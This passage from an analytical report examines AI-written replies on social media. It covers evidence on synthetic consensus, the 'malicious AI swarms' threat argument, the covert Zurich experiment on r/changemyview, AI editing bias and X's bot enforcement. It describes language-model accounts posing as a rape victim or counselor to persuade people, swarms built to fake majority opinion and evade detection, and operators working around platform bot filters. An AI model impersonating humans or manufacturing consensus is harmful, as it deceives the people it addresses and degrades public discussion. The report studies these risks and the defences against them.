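The middle row comes closest to measuring synthetic consensus, the appearance of agreement that a few operators create through many accounts. After a week with the right-wing accounts, participants placed themselves further left relative to the country, presumably because the country now seemed further right. Alister and colleagues find it notable that such a small number of posts had any effect, given that people often argued back and some may not have seen every post.

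The comparison is less reliable than it looks because each condition was a single community in its own week, and its members talked to each other. One unusually combative participant could have influenced a whole condition, and the statistical tests don't account for this because they treat participants as independent. The last row also suggests that left-wing and right-wing accounts had almost the same effect on people's sense of national agreement, even though only one of the differences was significant. Alister and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

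### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, make the best-known case that language models will turn effects like these into a political danger. *Science* published the paper in January 2026. By a swarm they mean a group of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories, which pursue a shared goal in varied tones, adapt to how people respond, need little supervision and can work across platforms. Their argument about synthetic consensus has roughly five steps:

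1. One operator runs many accounts that look like unrelated people.
2. The accounts spread the same message in separate communities and make it look popular by liking posts.
3. Readers mistake the agreement for a majority view that crosses political lines.
4. Readers change their own opinions to match, because they respond to what their peers think more than to evidence.
5. Some readers pass the message on, which makes the false consensus partly real.

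Schroeder and colleagues call these "conditional claims", which are more likely to come true where platforms reward engagement and make it hard to tell who is posting. They also worry about the judgment of crowds. The average of many people's estimates can be better than an expert's because errors cancel out, but only if the errors are independent. By the formula above, the average of 100 estimates with a correlation of 0.2 is about as accurate as the average of five independent ones.

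Operators can already run many accounts at once, as they did with the fox8 botnet and the political network that Linvill and Warren studied, but both were crude compared with a swarm. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, which examines the risk in Mali and Ethiopia, still described the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched".

The experiments give stronger support to the claim that readers mistake coordinated agreement for popular opinion than to the rest of the argument. Lewandowsky and colleagues found a gap of 16 points, and Zerback and Töpfl found a bias after a few comments. But none of the experiments tested whether the effect accumulates when people see the same message in several communities, which is what would make a swarm more powerful than ordinary sock puppets.

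It is much less clear that readers then adopt the opinion. Lewandowsky and colleagues found no direct effect of comments on climate attitudes in their full sample, although they found one among careful readers. Comments did change perceived consensus, and people who perceived more agreement with climate science accepted it more. From this indirect link, they calculated that hostile comments under the pro-science post would lower acceptance by 0.13 on a five-point scale. But people who read that post actually averaged 3.41 with supportive comments and 3.40 with hostile ones.

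In the same experiment, the post itself clearly affected climate attitudes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people respond more to peers than to evidence, at least when the evidence is a full article and the peers are anonymous strangers.

Other results also give little support to the idea that perceived consensus changes people's own beliefs. Dash and colleagues found no significant effect on belief across all participants. On Magpie, beliefs moved slightly, but the people whose beliefs changed most were not noticeably those whose view of national opinion had changed most. If perceived consensus were driving the change, they should have been the same people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people read three messages from peers on each of three topics, including universal basic income, and the overall distribution of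 opinion barely changed. On average, the messages moved them slightly toward more balanced positions.

Some evidence suggests that people repeat what bots write when there are enough bots. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups of people and language model agents played a game in which they had to agree on a description. When agents made up one eighth of the group, they seemed to adapt to the people's language more than the people adapted to theirs, although the difference was not significant. When agents dominated the group, people moved toward the agents' language. These agents were not promoting a message. A swarm would push harder, but it would also need to make up a large part of a community to have the same advantage, and few reply sections seem to be that heavily automated. In the experiment by Dash and colleagues, neither kind of repetition made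 people more willing to share a campaign's posts, and verbatim repetition made them less willing.

### How many people a campaign reaches

The main evidence against alarm comes from real campaigns. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that ran fake accounts by hand, tried to influence Americans on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eady and colleagues, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. In another version of their paper, Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that field experiments find "modest, if any, attitude shifts". A skeptic can reasonably infer that most influence campaigns reach mainly a small audience and change few minds within it.

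Schroeder and colleagues reply that the Russian operation depended on human workers, who are expensive and slow to learn what works. Language models remove much of this cost. They also note that the agency wanted to spread distrust as well as change votes, so the lack of a measured effect on opinions doesn't prove it failed.

This argument is only partly convincing, because making posts easier to write doesn't give them an audience. The political accounts that Linvill and Warren found used a language model, and their typical post still got only several dozen views. If a campaign's content keeps reaching the same 1% of users, more of it will mostly give those users more to read. Replying under popular posts may help a campaign reach more people, but a platform can still rank those replies low enough that few people see them.

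The skeptics' evidence is also incomplete, because the study of the Russian campaign measured opinions and turnout, while the strongest laboratory effects are on perceived consensus. A campaign could make people misjudge what their neighbors think without changing how they vote, and a study of votes would not detect this.

Both sides could be right about their own evidence, because laboratory experiments measure the effect on people who see the messages, and studies of campaigns mostly measure the effect on everyone. The two are related by

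average effect = share of people reached × effect on each person reached

Suppose a campaign shifts perceived support by 16 points among people who see it, the gap between the two kinds of thread in the Lewandowsky experiment. This assumption is generous, because the campaign's messages would compete with everyone else's. If the campaign reaches 2% of a country's voters, the average shift is 0.3 points, too small for a survey to detect. If it reaches half the members of a 500-person neighborhood group, the average shift is 8 points. Synthetic consensus may therefore be more effective in a dispute about a housing development or a school closure, where a few accounts can reach most of the people who care, than in elections, which have received most of the attention.

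### Farms that agree with everyone

An engagement farm can distort what readers think others believe even when its operators have no opinion to promote. Readers could have taken the Great Barrier Reef accounts as evidence of a surge in public concern. More often, a farm's accounts agree with whatever post they reply to.

In the parking charge example, 40% of the people who reply support the charge and 60% oppose it. One popular post supports the charge and another opposes it. Each post gets ten human replies in those proportions, and a farm then adds five more to each.

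| Original post | Human replies that agree with the post | All replies that agree, if the farm agrees with every post | All replies that agree, if the farm disagrees with every post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the charge | 40% | 60% | 27% |
| Opposes the charge | 60% | 73% | 40% |

With human replies alone, the thread under the post supporting the charge and the thread under the post opposing it show the same balance of opinion. When the farm agrees with every post, readers of the first thread see a majority for the charge, and readers of the second see a larger majority against it. Each side then has reason to think that most of the town agrees with it. A farm that disagrees with every post, as the accounts that "respectfully disagree" on Bluesky did, makes both sides look outnumbered.

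Two experiments make it plausible that machine-written replies change what readers think others believe, though nobody seems to have tested this with an actual engagement farm. Lewandowsky and colleagues found that agreeing comments raised perceived support equally whether the post accepted or rejected climate science. Luzsa and Mayr (2021), in *False Consensus in the Echo Chamber*, found that people who saw news feeds biased toward their own opinions perceived more public support for those opinions.

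Typical farm replies may have a weaker effect than the comments in the Lewandowsky experiment, which argued a position at some length. "Great insight! What inspired this?" is friendly but takes no position, and a reader may not count it as agreement. But farms reply to far more posts than any political campaign would, on subjects where nobody is watching for manipulation.

AI-assisted replies could also shift the apparent balance of opinion if language models tend to edit people's views in the same direction. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) measured how a small Google model changed the opinions in texts it edited, then simulated a network in which some users posted the edited versions. The model made texts about abortion more favorable to it. As more simulated users adopted the model, average opinion, initially against abortion, became more favorable. The simulation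 assumes that people move toward the opinions they read, the part of the swarm argument with the weakest experimental support. Even if they don't, the edited replies would misrepresent what people think, because each person could approve a slight change without noticing that the model was changing everyone else's replies in the same way.

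## What machine-written replies do to persuasion and to the conversation

A single reply with a good argument can change a reader's mind, even if it doesn't make the view seem widely held. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure this in a real reply section between November 2024 and March 2025, without telling its users.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a subreddit of almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing enough to reconsider gives it a "delta", and the Zurich team used deltas as its measure of persuasion. The team's anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the replies were produced:

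1. A language model discarded posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023.
2. Software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalization condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had won deltas.
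3. The software generated 16 candidate replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament.
4. One of the team's accounts posted the winner after a random delay, typically of about 15 minutes.

A researcher checked every reply for harmful content before it went out, so the accounts were not fully automated. The team replied to 1,061 posts and analyzed the 478 that were still up afterward.

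| Source of the reply | Share that received a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model with personal details | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Model with the post only | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Model trained on winning comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Profiling the posters, which caused much of the later outrage, made almost no difference. This is somewhat surprising because *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) cites a randomized trial in which a model was more persuasive than human opponents when it had personal information, but its advantage was less clear without it.

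The draft emphasizes that machine-written replies did three to six times as well as human ones, but this is its weakest comparison. The team randomly assigned posts to one of three kinds of machine reply, but did not randomize between machine and human replies. The human figure covers every direct reply to a post, however hasty, while each machine reply had been chosen over 15 others. People also choose which posts to answer, and they answer posts about recent news, which the models skipped.

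The team made a fairer comparison with "experts" who had earned at least 30 deltas before the experiment. The personalized replies had a higher success rate than 98% of them. This result is harder to dismiss, although the experts also chose which posts to answer.

Another worry is that 55% of the posts had disappeared. If the replies to those posts were spread evenly across the conditions and none had won a delta, the two best rates would fall to about 8%, still well above 3%. The missing posts alone probably don't explain the gap.

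The meaning of a delta is less clear. The people who award deltas have come to a forum for changing one's mind and asked for counterarguments. In one exchange reproduced in the draft, the poster gives a delta with thanks for raising factors they had ignored, which is not the same as changing sides. Nobody checked whether posters still held their new opinions a week later. The experiment also didn't measure the effect on the thread's other readers, who are the main audience for a reply farm.

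The replies were also unusually long. Jaidka and Ahmed report a median of 226 words, closer to a short essay than to the one-line praise that engagement farmers post. Much larger studies of AI persuasion exist, but they don't test the effect on people reading a thread. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, for example, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people who were talking to a chatbot.

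Outsiders can't settle these doubts by redoing the analysis. Reddit allowed the moderators to release the comments, but the archive doesn't show which experimental condition each one belonged to. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can write long replies that receptive people find persuasive, but it doesn't reliably show how much more persuasive the model was than people.

### Invented experience

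Many of the replies relied on false identities. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators' announcement to the subreddit, lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

To find out how common this was, Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label the 1,532 released comments. About 43% claimed a personal identity, 65% appealed to personal experience, and 75% appealed to outside sources such as research or laws. In earlier studies of human arguments on the same subreddit, most comments made no claim to authority. Of the machine-written comments, 93% disagreed with or corrected the poster. Jaidka and Ahmed describe this as far above the human level, but they had no human comments from the same threads for comparison. The subreddit's rules also require every direct reply to challenge the post, so the figure may reflect the rules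 more than the models.

Invented experience matters because readers can reasonably treat experience as evidence. One account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, which made it appear to know something its readers didn't. The Zurich team never compared replies with and without such claims, so nobody can say how much of the persuasion came from good arguments and how much from false testimony.

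The team also reports that no user ever raised a concern that AI had written the replies, and infers that AI-powered botnets could blend into online communities. The lack of complaints is limited evidence for this, because members who had suspicions may have kept quiet under the subreddit's Rule 3. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to reassure members that the rule did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts. Reddit's spam filters did eventually shadowban 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their comments without notifying the operators, according to Administrata, a website that reposted 404 Media's report on the experiment.

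### Consent and the response

The subreddit bans undisclosed AI-generated comments, and the researchers told the moderators about the experiment only in March 2025, after it had ended. They apologized for breaking the rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission and that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the subreddit's discussions, without experimenting on anyone.

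The university's ethics committee had seen the plan and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, a spokesperson told 404 Media for *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice wasn't binding. According to the moderators, the researchers switched from the values-based arguments the committee had approved to personalized ones without consulting it again. In the prompt they used to profile posters, the researchers told the model that the posters had consented.

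After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. The moderators told their members about the experiment on April 26. Within days, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the remaining accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish.

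Critics disagreed with the university about the harm. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, who asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots and, if they didn't, whether the community could do its job. On this view, most of the damage fell on people who never received one of the replies.

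### What happens to the quality of a discussion

AI-assisted replies raise a different problem, because the people posting them are real and mean to take part. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of giving everyone in a discussion an AI writing tool in *The impact of generative AI on social media*. They put 680 Americans into groups of five on a site resembling Reddit. The groups discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four GPT-4o tools: a chat assistant, a button that suggested ways to start a comment, feedback on drafts, or ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral.

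People wrote longer comments with every tool. With the chat assistant, the average length rose from about 19 words to 29. Participants rated the discussion as less informative and lower in quality when the group had the chat assistant or the conversation starters, and dislikes increased with all four tools. They also rated the replies they received lower than without AI, except in the groups with ready-made replies, where there was weak evidence of slightly higher ratings.

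Møller and colleagues conclude that AI tools can make the rest of a conversation worse, even for people who don't use them. The ratings don't quite establish this, because the study compares whole groups, whose discussions mixed assisted and unassisted comments. It also had only 136 groups, and one tiresome member could make a discussion worse for the other four.

Participants who used the ready-made replies chose the agreeing version 49% of the time and the disagreeing one 21% of the time. On universal basic income, the most political topic, they chose the agreeing version 51% of the time. If people use such tools similarly elsewhere, AI-assisted replies could make reply sections look more agreeable than the people in them are. The experiment can't confirm this because the published results don't include how often people without the tool agreed with each other.

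Agents that post on their own can have some good effects, such as leaving fewer people without a reply. In the experiment in *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), 63% of the people who posted in discussions without AI got no reply. That fell to 27% with generic AI agents and 21% with agents that had personas. Without AI, nobody got a reply within five minutes. People who got a reply that quickly usually posted again, while those who got one later had typically left. This may also help explain why engagement farmers use software to answer within minutes and end with a question.

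Some of those machine replies seem to have replaced human ones, so a badly designed agent can give people more replies overall but fewer from each other. Participants wrote an average of 0.48 replies to one another in human-only discussions and 0.35 when generic agents were present, a fall of about a quarter. There was no such fall when the agents had personas (0.50).

Agents can be useful without hiding that they are AI. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, found that their bot introduced a wider range of arguments even when participants knew it was AI. AI can also help without posting replies. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, found that summaries improved the quality of people's comments but reduced engagement. Platforms that earn money from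 engagement therefore have little reason to offer them.

### How small edits could shift average opinion

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* simulated a shift in opinion on abortion that began with small changes to individual posts. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics and told them to preserve each writer's voice and meaning. They used classifiers to score the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and compared the scores before and after editing.

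All the models shifted opinions on at least some topics. The small Google model used in the simulation moved posts from Twitter toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism. Those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which suggests that the model was partly making posts more positive rather than following a consistent political line. A reply tool with this tendency would turn lukewarm replies into enthusiastic ones.

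The rest of the argument depends on a mathematical model of how people influence each other. At each step, every user's opinion becomes a weighted average of the opinion they started with and the opinions they see:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i × x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) × Σ_j W_ij × y_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is user i's opinion at step t, and λ_i is the user's stubbornness, the weight given to their starting opinion. W_ij is user j's share of the influence on user i, and these shares add up to 1. y_j(t) is the opinion in user j's post after the AI has edited it.

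Suppose everyone starts at 0.40 and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way toward 0.80. The first posts then express 0.44. If λ is 0.3, the users who read them move to 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.428. The AI edits their next posts as well, so those express about 0.465, and readers move again. Opinion eventually settles at about 0.476, a total shift of 0.076, which is nearly twice the 0.04 that the first edit produced.

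If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the total shift is

total shift = one-edit shift × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

where m is the share of the original opinion that survives an edit, 0.9 in this example. The result depends heavily on stubbornness.

| Stubbornness (λ) | Total shift as a multiple of one edit | Final average opinion, starting from 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
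| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.41 |

The network amplifies the AI's bias only if people give more than about half of the weight to what others post. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran more realistic simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom used the AI editor, and found shifts of up to 8.9 times the bias of one edit. In the simple formula, the multiple cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is the weight people give their own starting opinion, so reaching 8.9 would require a λ of about 0.1. The simulations used more complicated edits, so this is only a guide, but it suggests that the 8.9 figure describes people who give their starting opinion very little weight.

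Real people seem to be more stubborn than that, at least on political questions. In an experiment described earlier, 391 people read messages from peers, and the distribution of their opinions barely changed. The rule also doesn't allow readers to move away from what they read, or to discount posts that sound machine-written. The researchers used real connections between users but assigned starting opinions at random, whereas people on real networks tend to follow others who already agree with them.

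The measured bias in the edits doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. Whoever writes a tool's instructions can also change that bias, perhaps without intending to. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the instructions for X's "Explain this post" button, which has Grok add context to other people's posts. Grok supported posts against abortion more often than posts for abortion rights. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they removed one instruction telling Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives".

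### Withdrawal and false accusations

People who distrust replies can shut strangers out, stop posting, or treat the people who answer them as bots. There is some evidence for each, but much of it is indirect.

In October 2023, X let users limit replies to verified accounts, Fortune (2023) reported. Roboin's *X tests new reply control option targeting followers of followed accounts* (2026) describes a newer setting that allows replies only from accounts the poster follows and the accounts those people follow. BeInCrypto reports that in March 2026, Nikita Bier of X was still predicting that spam would soon become unprofitable. Digital Today interprets Bier's later argument for the new setting as a retreat from the idea that X can solve the problem by detecting bots.

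These changes show that X expects people to want such restrictions, but X does not seem to have published figures on how many people use them. The restrictions keep out knowledgeable strangers as effectively as they keep out reply farms, and they most hurt real newcomers who have no connections.

There is less evidence that people stop posting. Ibrahim and Zaki found that requests for information on Reddit did not decline after ChatGPT appeared, and their main estimate rules out a fall as large as 8.3%. However, their comparison with hobby communities would again miss a change that affected both groups equally. In *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres, 2024), bots worsened activists' mood but did not make them less active, so people may keep using a reply section they dislike.

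People are more pessimistic when they describe their own trust. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing for online mental health support, participants expected that once such tools were common, people would doubt even replies written entirely by hand. One worried that people asking for help would wonder whether anyone had read their posts. Authenticity was also the most prominent shared concern in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026). In the comments under Retraction Watch's article, one reader wrote that if AI became common in online debates, "I at least would become unpersuadable". These are all fears and opinions, not measured changes in behavior.

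False suspicion is easier to document. At the end of the experiment by Møller and colleagues, participants said which members of their group they thought had used AI. In the groups without an AI tool, they suspected 13.8% of the others. A few of those people may have used ChatGPT in another window, but most of the suspicions were probably wrong. In the groups with tools, participants suspected between 38% and 44% of the others, which was an underestimate, since between 64% and 94% had used the tool at least once.

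As with detectors, most of readers' suspicions are wrong when machine-written replies are rare. If 5 of 100 people in a thread use AI, and readers suspect 40% of those five and 13.8% of the rest, about 13 of the 15 people they suspect will not have used AI.

Accusations that an account is a bot may have little to do with evidence. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, studied these accusations on Twitter and found that people mostly used the word "bot" to deny that an opponent was human. They warn researchers not to treat accusations as a reliable sign of automation. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* likewise notes that people may dismiss accounts with opposing political views by calling them bots. Language models have made such dismissals more believable, because a fluent, relevant reply no longer proves that a person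 wrote it.

Even long acquaintance may not convince a determined skeptic that someone online is human. The evidence here is only an anecdote, from another exchange under Retraction Watch's article. One reader described a close-knit Reddit group devoted to a 15-year-old video game and was sure its members were human, having come to know many of them well. Another reader advised double-checking some of them, because Reddit was "basically 95% bots at this point".

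## What platforms forbid and how they enforce it

Readers can ignore or report a reply they suspect is machine-written, but only the platform can remove the account that posted it. X is the easiest platform to study because it has explicit rules for AI replies and announced repeated crackdowns in 2026.

### What X allows

Anyone who wants to run an AI reply bot on X needs the company's written approval first, according to X's *Automation rules* (2026). Approval does not exempt the bot from X's rules for automated replies in general:

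- The recipient must have asked for a reply or clearly shown that they want one, for example by mentioning the bot or answering one of its posts. Following the bot does not count.
- The bot may send only one reply per interaction.
- The recipient must have an easy way to opt out.
- The bot may not reply to a post just because a keyword search found it.

X's developer guidelines also require automated accounts to carry an "Automated" label on their profiles, state in their bios that they are bots and who operates them, and link to an account that a person manages. Even an approved AI bot may not impersonate a human.

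These rules forbid nearly everything that reply farms do. The operator of a trigger bot has no practical way to get strangers' permission before replying to them. An "Automated" label would defeat the purpose of a sock puppet, which is to pass as an ordinary user. Reply tools that work around the clock also break the rules. X requires their makers to get the customer's express consent to each type of automated action, but the customer can't consent for the strangers who receive the replies.

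| Kind of reply | Allowed on X? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger bot answers every post that contains "metamask" | No | The posts' authors have not opted in |
| A labeled AI bot answers people who mention it | Yes, with X's written approval | The recipients have asked for a reply |
| A tool sends AI replies to strangers from its customer's account | No | The customer has consented, but the recipients have not |
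| One operator uses several accounts to promote the same product | No | X bans this whether or not software runs the accounts |
| A person posts a reply that a language model drafted | Apparently yes | The automation rules cover automated posting, not drafting |

X's position on AI-assisted replies is the least clear. According to Social Media Today, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, wrote in February 2026 that X would probably suspend an account "if a human is not tapping on the screen". By that test, someone who posts 200 model-drafted replies a day by hand is not running an automated account.

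X could still treat those replies as spam. *Authenticity* (2025), X's policy on fake accounts and manipulation, prohibits "bulk, aggressive, high-volume unsolicited replies". X doesn't specify a number, so a heavy user of a reply tool can't tell where the limit is.

The same policy prohibits buying and selling accounts, which reply farms probably do. It also lets one person run up to ten accounts if they serve different purposes. For minor violations, X may delete a post, rank the account's replies lower, or ask the user to solve a puzzle or supply a phone number. For severe violations, it permanently suspends the account the first time it detects one.

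### The crackdowns of 2026

On February 23, X began to enforce part of its opt-in rule through its API. Software can now reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned the software's account or quoted one of its posts, according to Cubbins of the technology site PiunikaWeb. The limit applies to the Free, Basic, Pro and pay-per-use plans, but not to Enterprise customers or what X calls Public Utility apps. Software on any plan can still publish original posts.

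Cubbins predicted that scripts that flood popular posts with AI replies would now "completely fail". Those that used an ordinary API plan presumably did, but an operator can bypass the API by having software control X's website or phone app. X forbids this too and may permanently suspend anyone who does it. However, X has to detect the software first, whereas it can simply reject a reply sent through the API.

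The next measures also affected real people. In March, users complained that X had suspended them for "inauthentic behaviors" when they had done little more than like and repost posts, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. Bier said that a bug in a new spam filter had wrongly flagged some accounts for about 12 hours. PiunikaWeb later reported that X had reinstated 99% of the affected accounts.

On April 9, Bier announced that X was suspending 208 bots a minute. Some creators reported losing thousands of followers overnight. Bier also said that more than half of X's product team was working on spam.

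By May, Bier was promoting "Iron Slopdome", a set of measures against AI reply spam, and said two parts were still to come. Around the same time, X blocked long-standing users from posting or replying, with an error message that their activity looked automated. Cubbins links these complaints to X's tighter spam controls but notes that the error message is more than a decade old. The timing suggests a connection, but X does not seem to have confirmed one.

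In July, X removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to automate replies. This is the only count X has published that refers specifically to automated reply accounts. According to Bier's posts at the time, which Search Engine Journal collected, one spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X had blocked the previous method. Bier said that X now took 12 to 18 hours to respond to a new method, whereas it had taken months when the company was still called Twitter.

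In August, X announced that it had found the network of about 200,000 accounts mentioned earlier. About 200 of them were posting about American data centers, complaining about rising electricity bills and strain on the power grid, which X described as subjects of legitimate debate. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X did not say who ran the accounts, what tied them to China, how many people they reached, or what the other 199,800 were doing. X said it had suspended the accounts that violated its policy, so it is unclear whether all 200,000 are gone.

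Most recently, in October, X began requiring flagged accounts to pass a test meant to prove that the user is a real person, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026).

### What a removal count leaves out

In late 2024, X was suspending accounts about six times as fast as the 208 a minute that Bier announced in 2026 as a sign of progress. According to X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024*, the company suspended 335,675,897 accounts for manipulation and spam between July and December 2024, or about 1,270 a minute.

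The two figures may not count the same thing. The larger one could include accounts that X stopped as soon as they were created, while Bier may have meant established ones. Farms may also have been creating fewer accounts in 2026, or X may have been catching a smaller share of them. X has not explained the difference, so neither number shows whether enforcement improved.

X has also told British members of parliament that it suspended 800 million accounts in one year, which Cluley (2026), in *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year*, identifies as 2024. De Wolfe's *X suspends 800 million accounts in one year over manipulation attempts* puts X's monthly users at roughly 300 million. If so, X suspended more than twice as many accounts as it has monthly users, and most of the suspended accounts probably never had an audience.

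In late 2024, X was suspending 42,000 accounts about every 33 minutes. The July purge of 42,000 accounts may still have mattered more to readers than many larger ones, because those accounts were actively replying to people. Suspension totals don't reflect this, because an empty account counts the same as one that replies a thousand times a day.

A high removal count doesn't even show that a platform is good at finding bots. Suppose that farms create a accounts a day and that each one survives for L days on average before the platform removes it. Once the numbers settle down,

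active farm accounts = a × L

while the platform removes a accounts a day, whatever the value of L. If farms create 1,000 accounts a day, a platform that takes two days to find each one will have 2,000 of them active at any time. A platform that takes 100 days will have 100,000. Both will report removing 1,000 accounts a day.

When a platform improves its detection, removals rise for a while as it clears the backlog, then fall back to the rate at which farms create accounts. The July purge may have been the clearing of such a backlog. If so, fewer removals in later months would be a good sign, even though they would look like weaker enforcement.

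To find out how many fake accounts survive, researchers need a set of accounts they already know to be fake. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), who work with a NATO-affiliated research center in Riga, obtained one by buying fake engagement for *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*. Between September and November 2025, they published 126 posts from accounts they had set up on seven platforms, paid commercial sellers for likes, comments, shares, views and followers, and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered them. Five weeks later, X had removed 82% of those accounts on its platform.

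This is a good result for X, and it predates the crackdowns of 2026. But nearly one in five of the accounts survived for five weeks, even though they belonged to services that anyone could find and pay for. Many were also crude spam accounts. Accounts that use a language model to write replies that fit the conversation might survive longer.

Wifredo Fernández, a government affairs executive at X, told the members of parliament in March 2026 that the company was "quite confident" its remaining accounts were authentic. His claim is hard to reconcile with the test in late 2025, or with X's discovery of 42,000 chatbot accounts in July and 200,000 more in August, unless farms created nearly all of those accounts after March. The News International reported that one user who welcomed the July purge wrote that there seemed to be "millions more left", though nobody outside X can check that impression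 or Fernández's.

Removal counts also don't show how many operators come back. X forbids people it has suspended from opening new accounts, but a basic fake X account cost an average of 1.3 euro cents in the markets that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues checked. At that price, an operator could replace all 42,000 chatbot accounts for around €550. That would be nearly the whole loss for a scammer with disposable accounts, but engagement farmers also lost the followers they had gathered, so their losses were probably much larger.

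### Other platforms

Meta's *Account Integrity* policy covers automation more generally than X's rules do. It has no separate rule for AI replies, so it has no equivalent of X's written approval, label or limit of one reply per interaction. Meta may ask for information about who owns an account if someone has created or used it through scripting, unless the scripting goes through an authorized route and breaks no other rule. Meta can also restrict or disable accounts closely linked to a network that breaks its rules.

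On Reddit, individual communities can be stricter than the platform. The Zurich researchers broke r/changemyview's own ban on undisclosed AI comments, which its volunteer moderators had to enforce without Reddit's data on each account. LinkedIn's count of blocked comment attempts has the same weakness as X's removal counts.

The test by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues allows a fairer comparison between platforms, because the researchers used much the same method on each. In a separate part of the study, they ran ads and bought fake comments for them. The last column compares the number of comments that appeared within three days with the number ordered.

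| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still visible after four weeks | Fake comments delivered under ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 43% | about 25% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | 21% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | not tested |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% | 340% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% | 0% |

(The researchers give two different figures for TikTok's remaining engagement. They also tested VKontakte, a Russian network, which removed 96% of the fake accounts but left 70% of the engagement in place.)

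Of the six platforms in the table, X did best on the first two measures, but no platform did well on all three. TikTok removed hardly any of the fake accounts, yet none of the comments the researchers bought for their ads there appeared. On Instagram, the sellers delivered more than three times as many comments as the researchers had paid for. Sellers can also fail to deliver for reasons unrelated to the platform, so a low figure in the last column is not always due to the platform's enforcement.

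Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts, yet all of their engagement remained. The researchers checked the engagement a week earlier than the accounts, so Bluesky may have removed the accounts between the two checks. Or the likes and follows may have stayed in the totals after the accounts were gone, as they did on VKontakte. Removing an account helps someone reading a thread only if its replies disappear too.

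Reporting fake accounts made little difference. When the researchers reported a sample of them after five weeks, Facebook removed nearly a quarter and X removed only 2.5%. X had already removed most of its fake accounts by then, so the remaining ones may have been unusually hard to recognize.

TikTok was the only platform that discussed the findings with the researchers. It said it was improving each year, and that trends in manipulation also depend on the wider market and on how attackers change their methods. After the researchers gave TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity from those but not from the others. TikTok could evidently recognize the activity once someone pointed it out, but wasn't finding it routinely.

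The platforms' own figures are hard to compare. Meta publishes the number of fake accounts it removes from Facebook but not from Instagram. YouTube counts the channels it removes for spam, misleading content or scams, and Bluesky publishes annual totals. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues judged TikTok's reports the most informative, partly because they describe individual covert influence operations. As the researchers describe them, none of these figures separates automated replies from other spam.

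### Mistaken suspensions

X's figures also show little about how many real people it suspends. Human reviewers made only 183,343 of the 335.7 million suspensions for manipulation and spam in late 2024, or about one in 1,800, and software made the rest. At that scale, even a very accurate system will make many mistakes.

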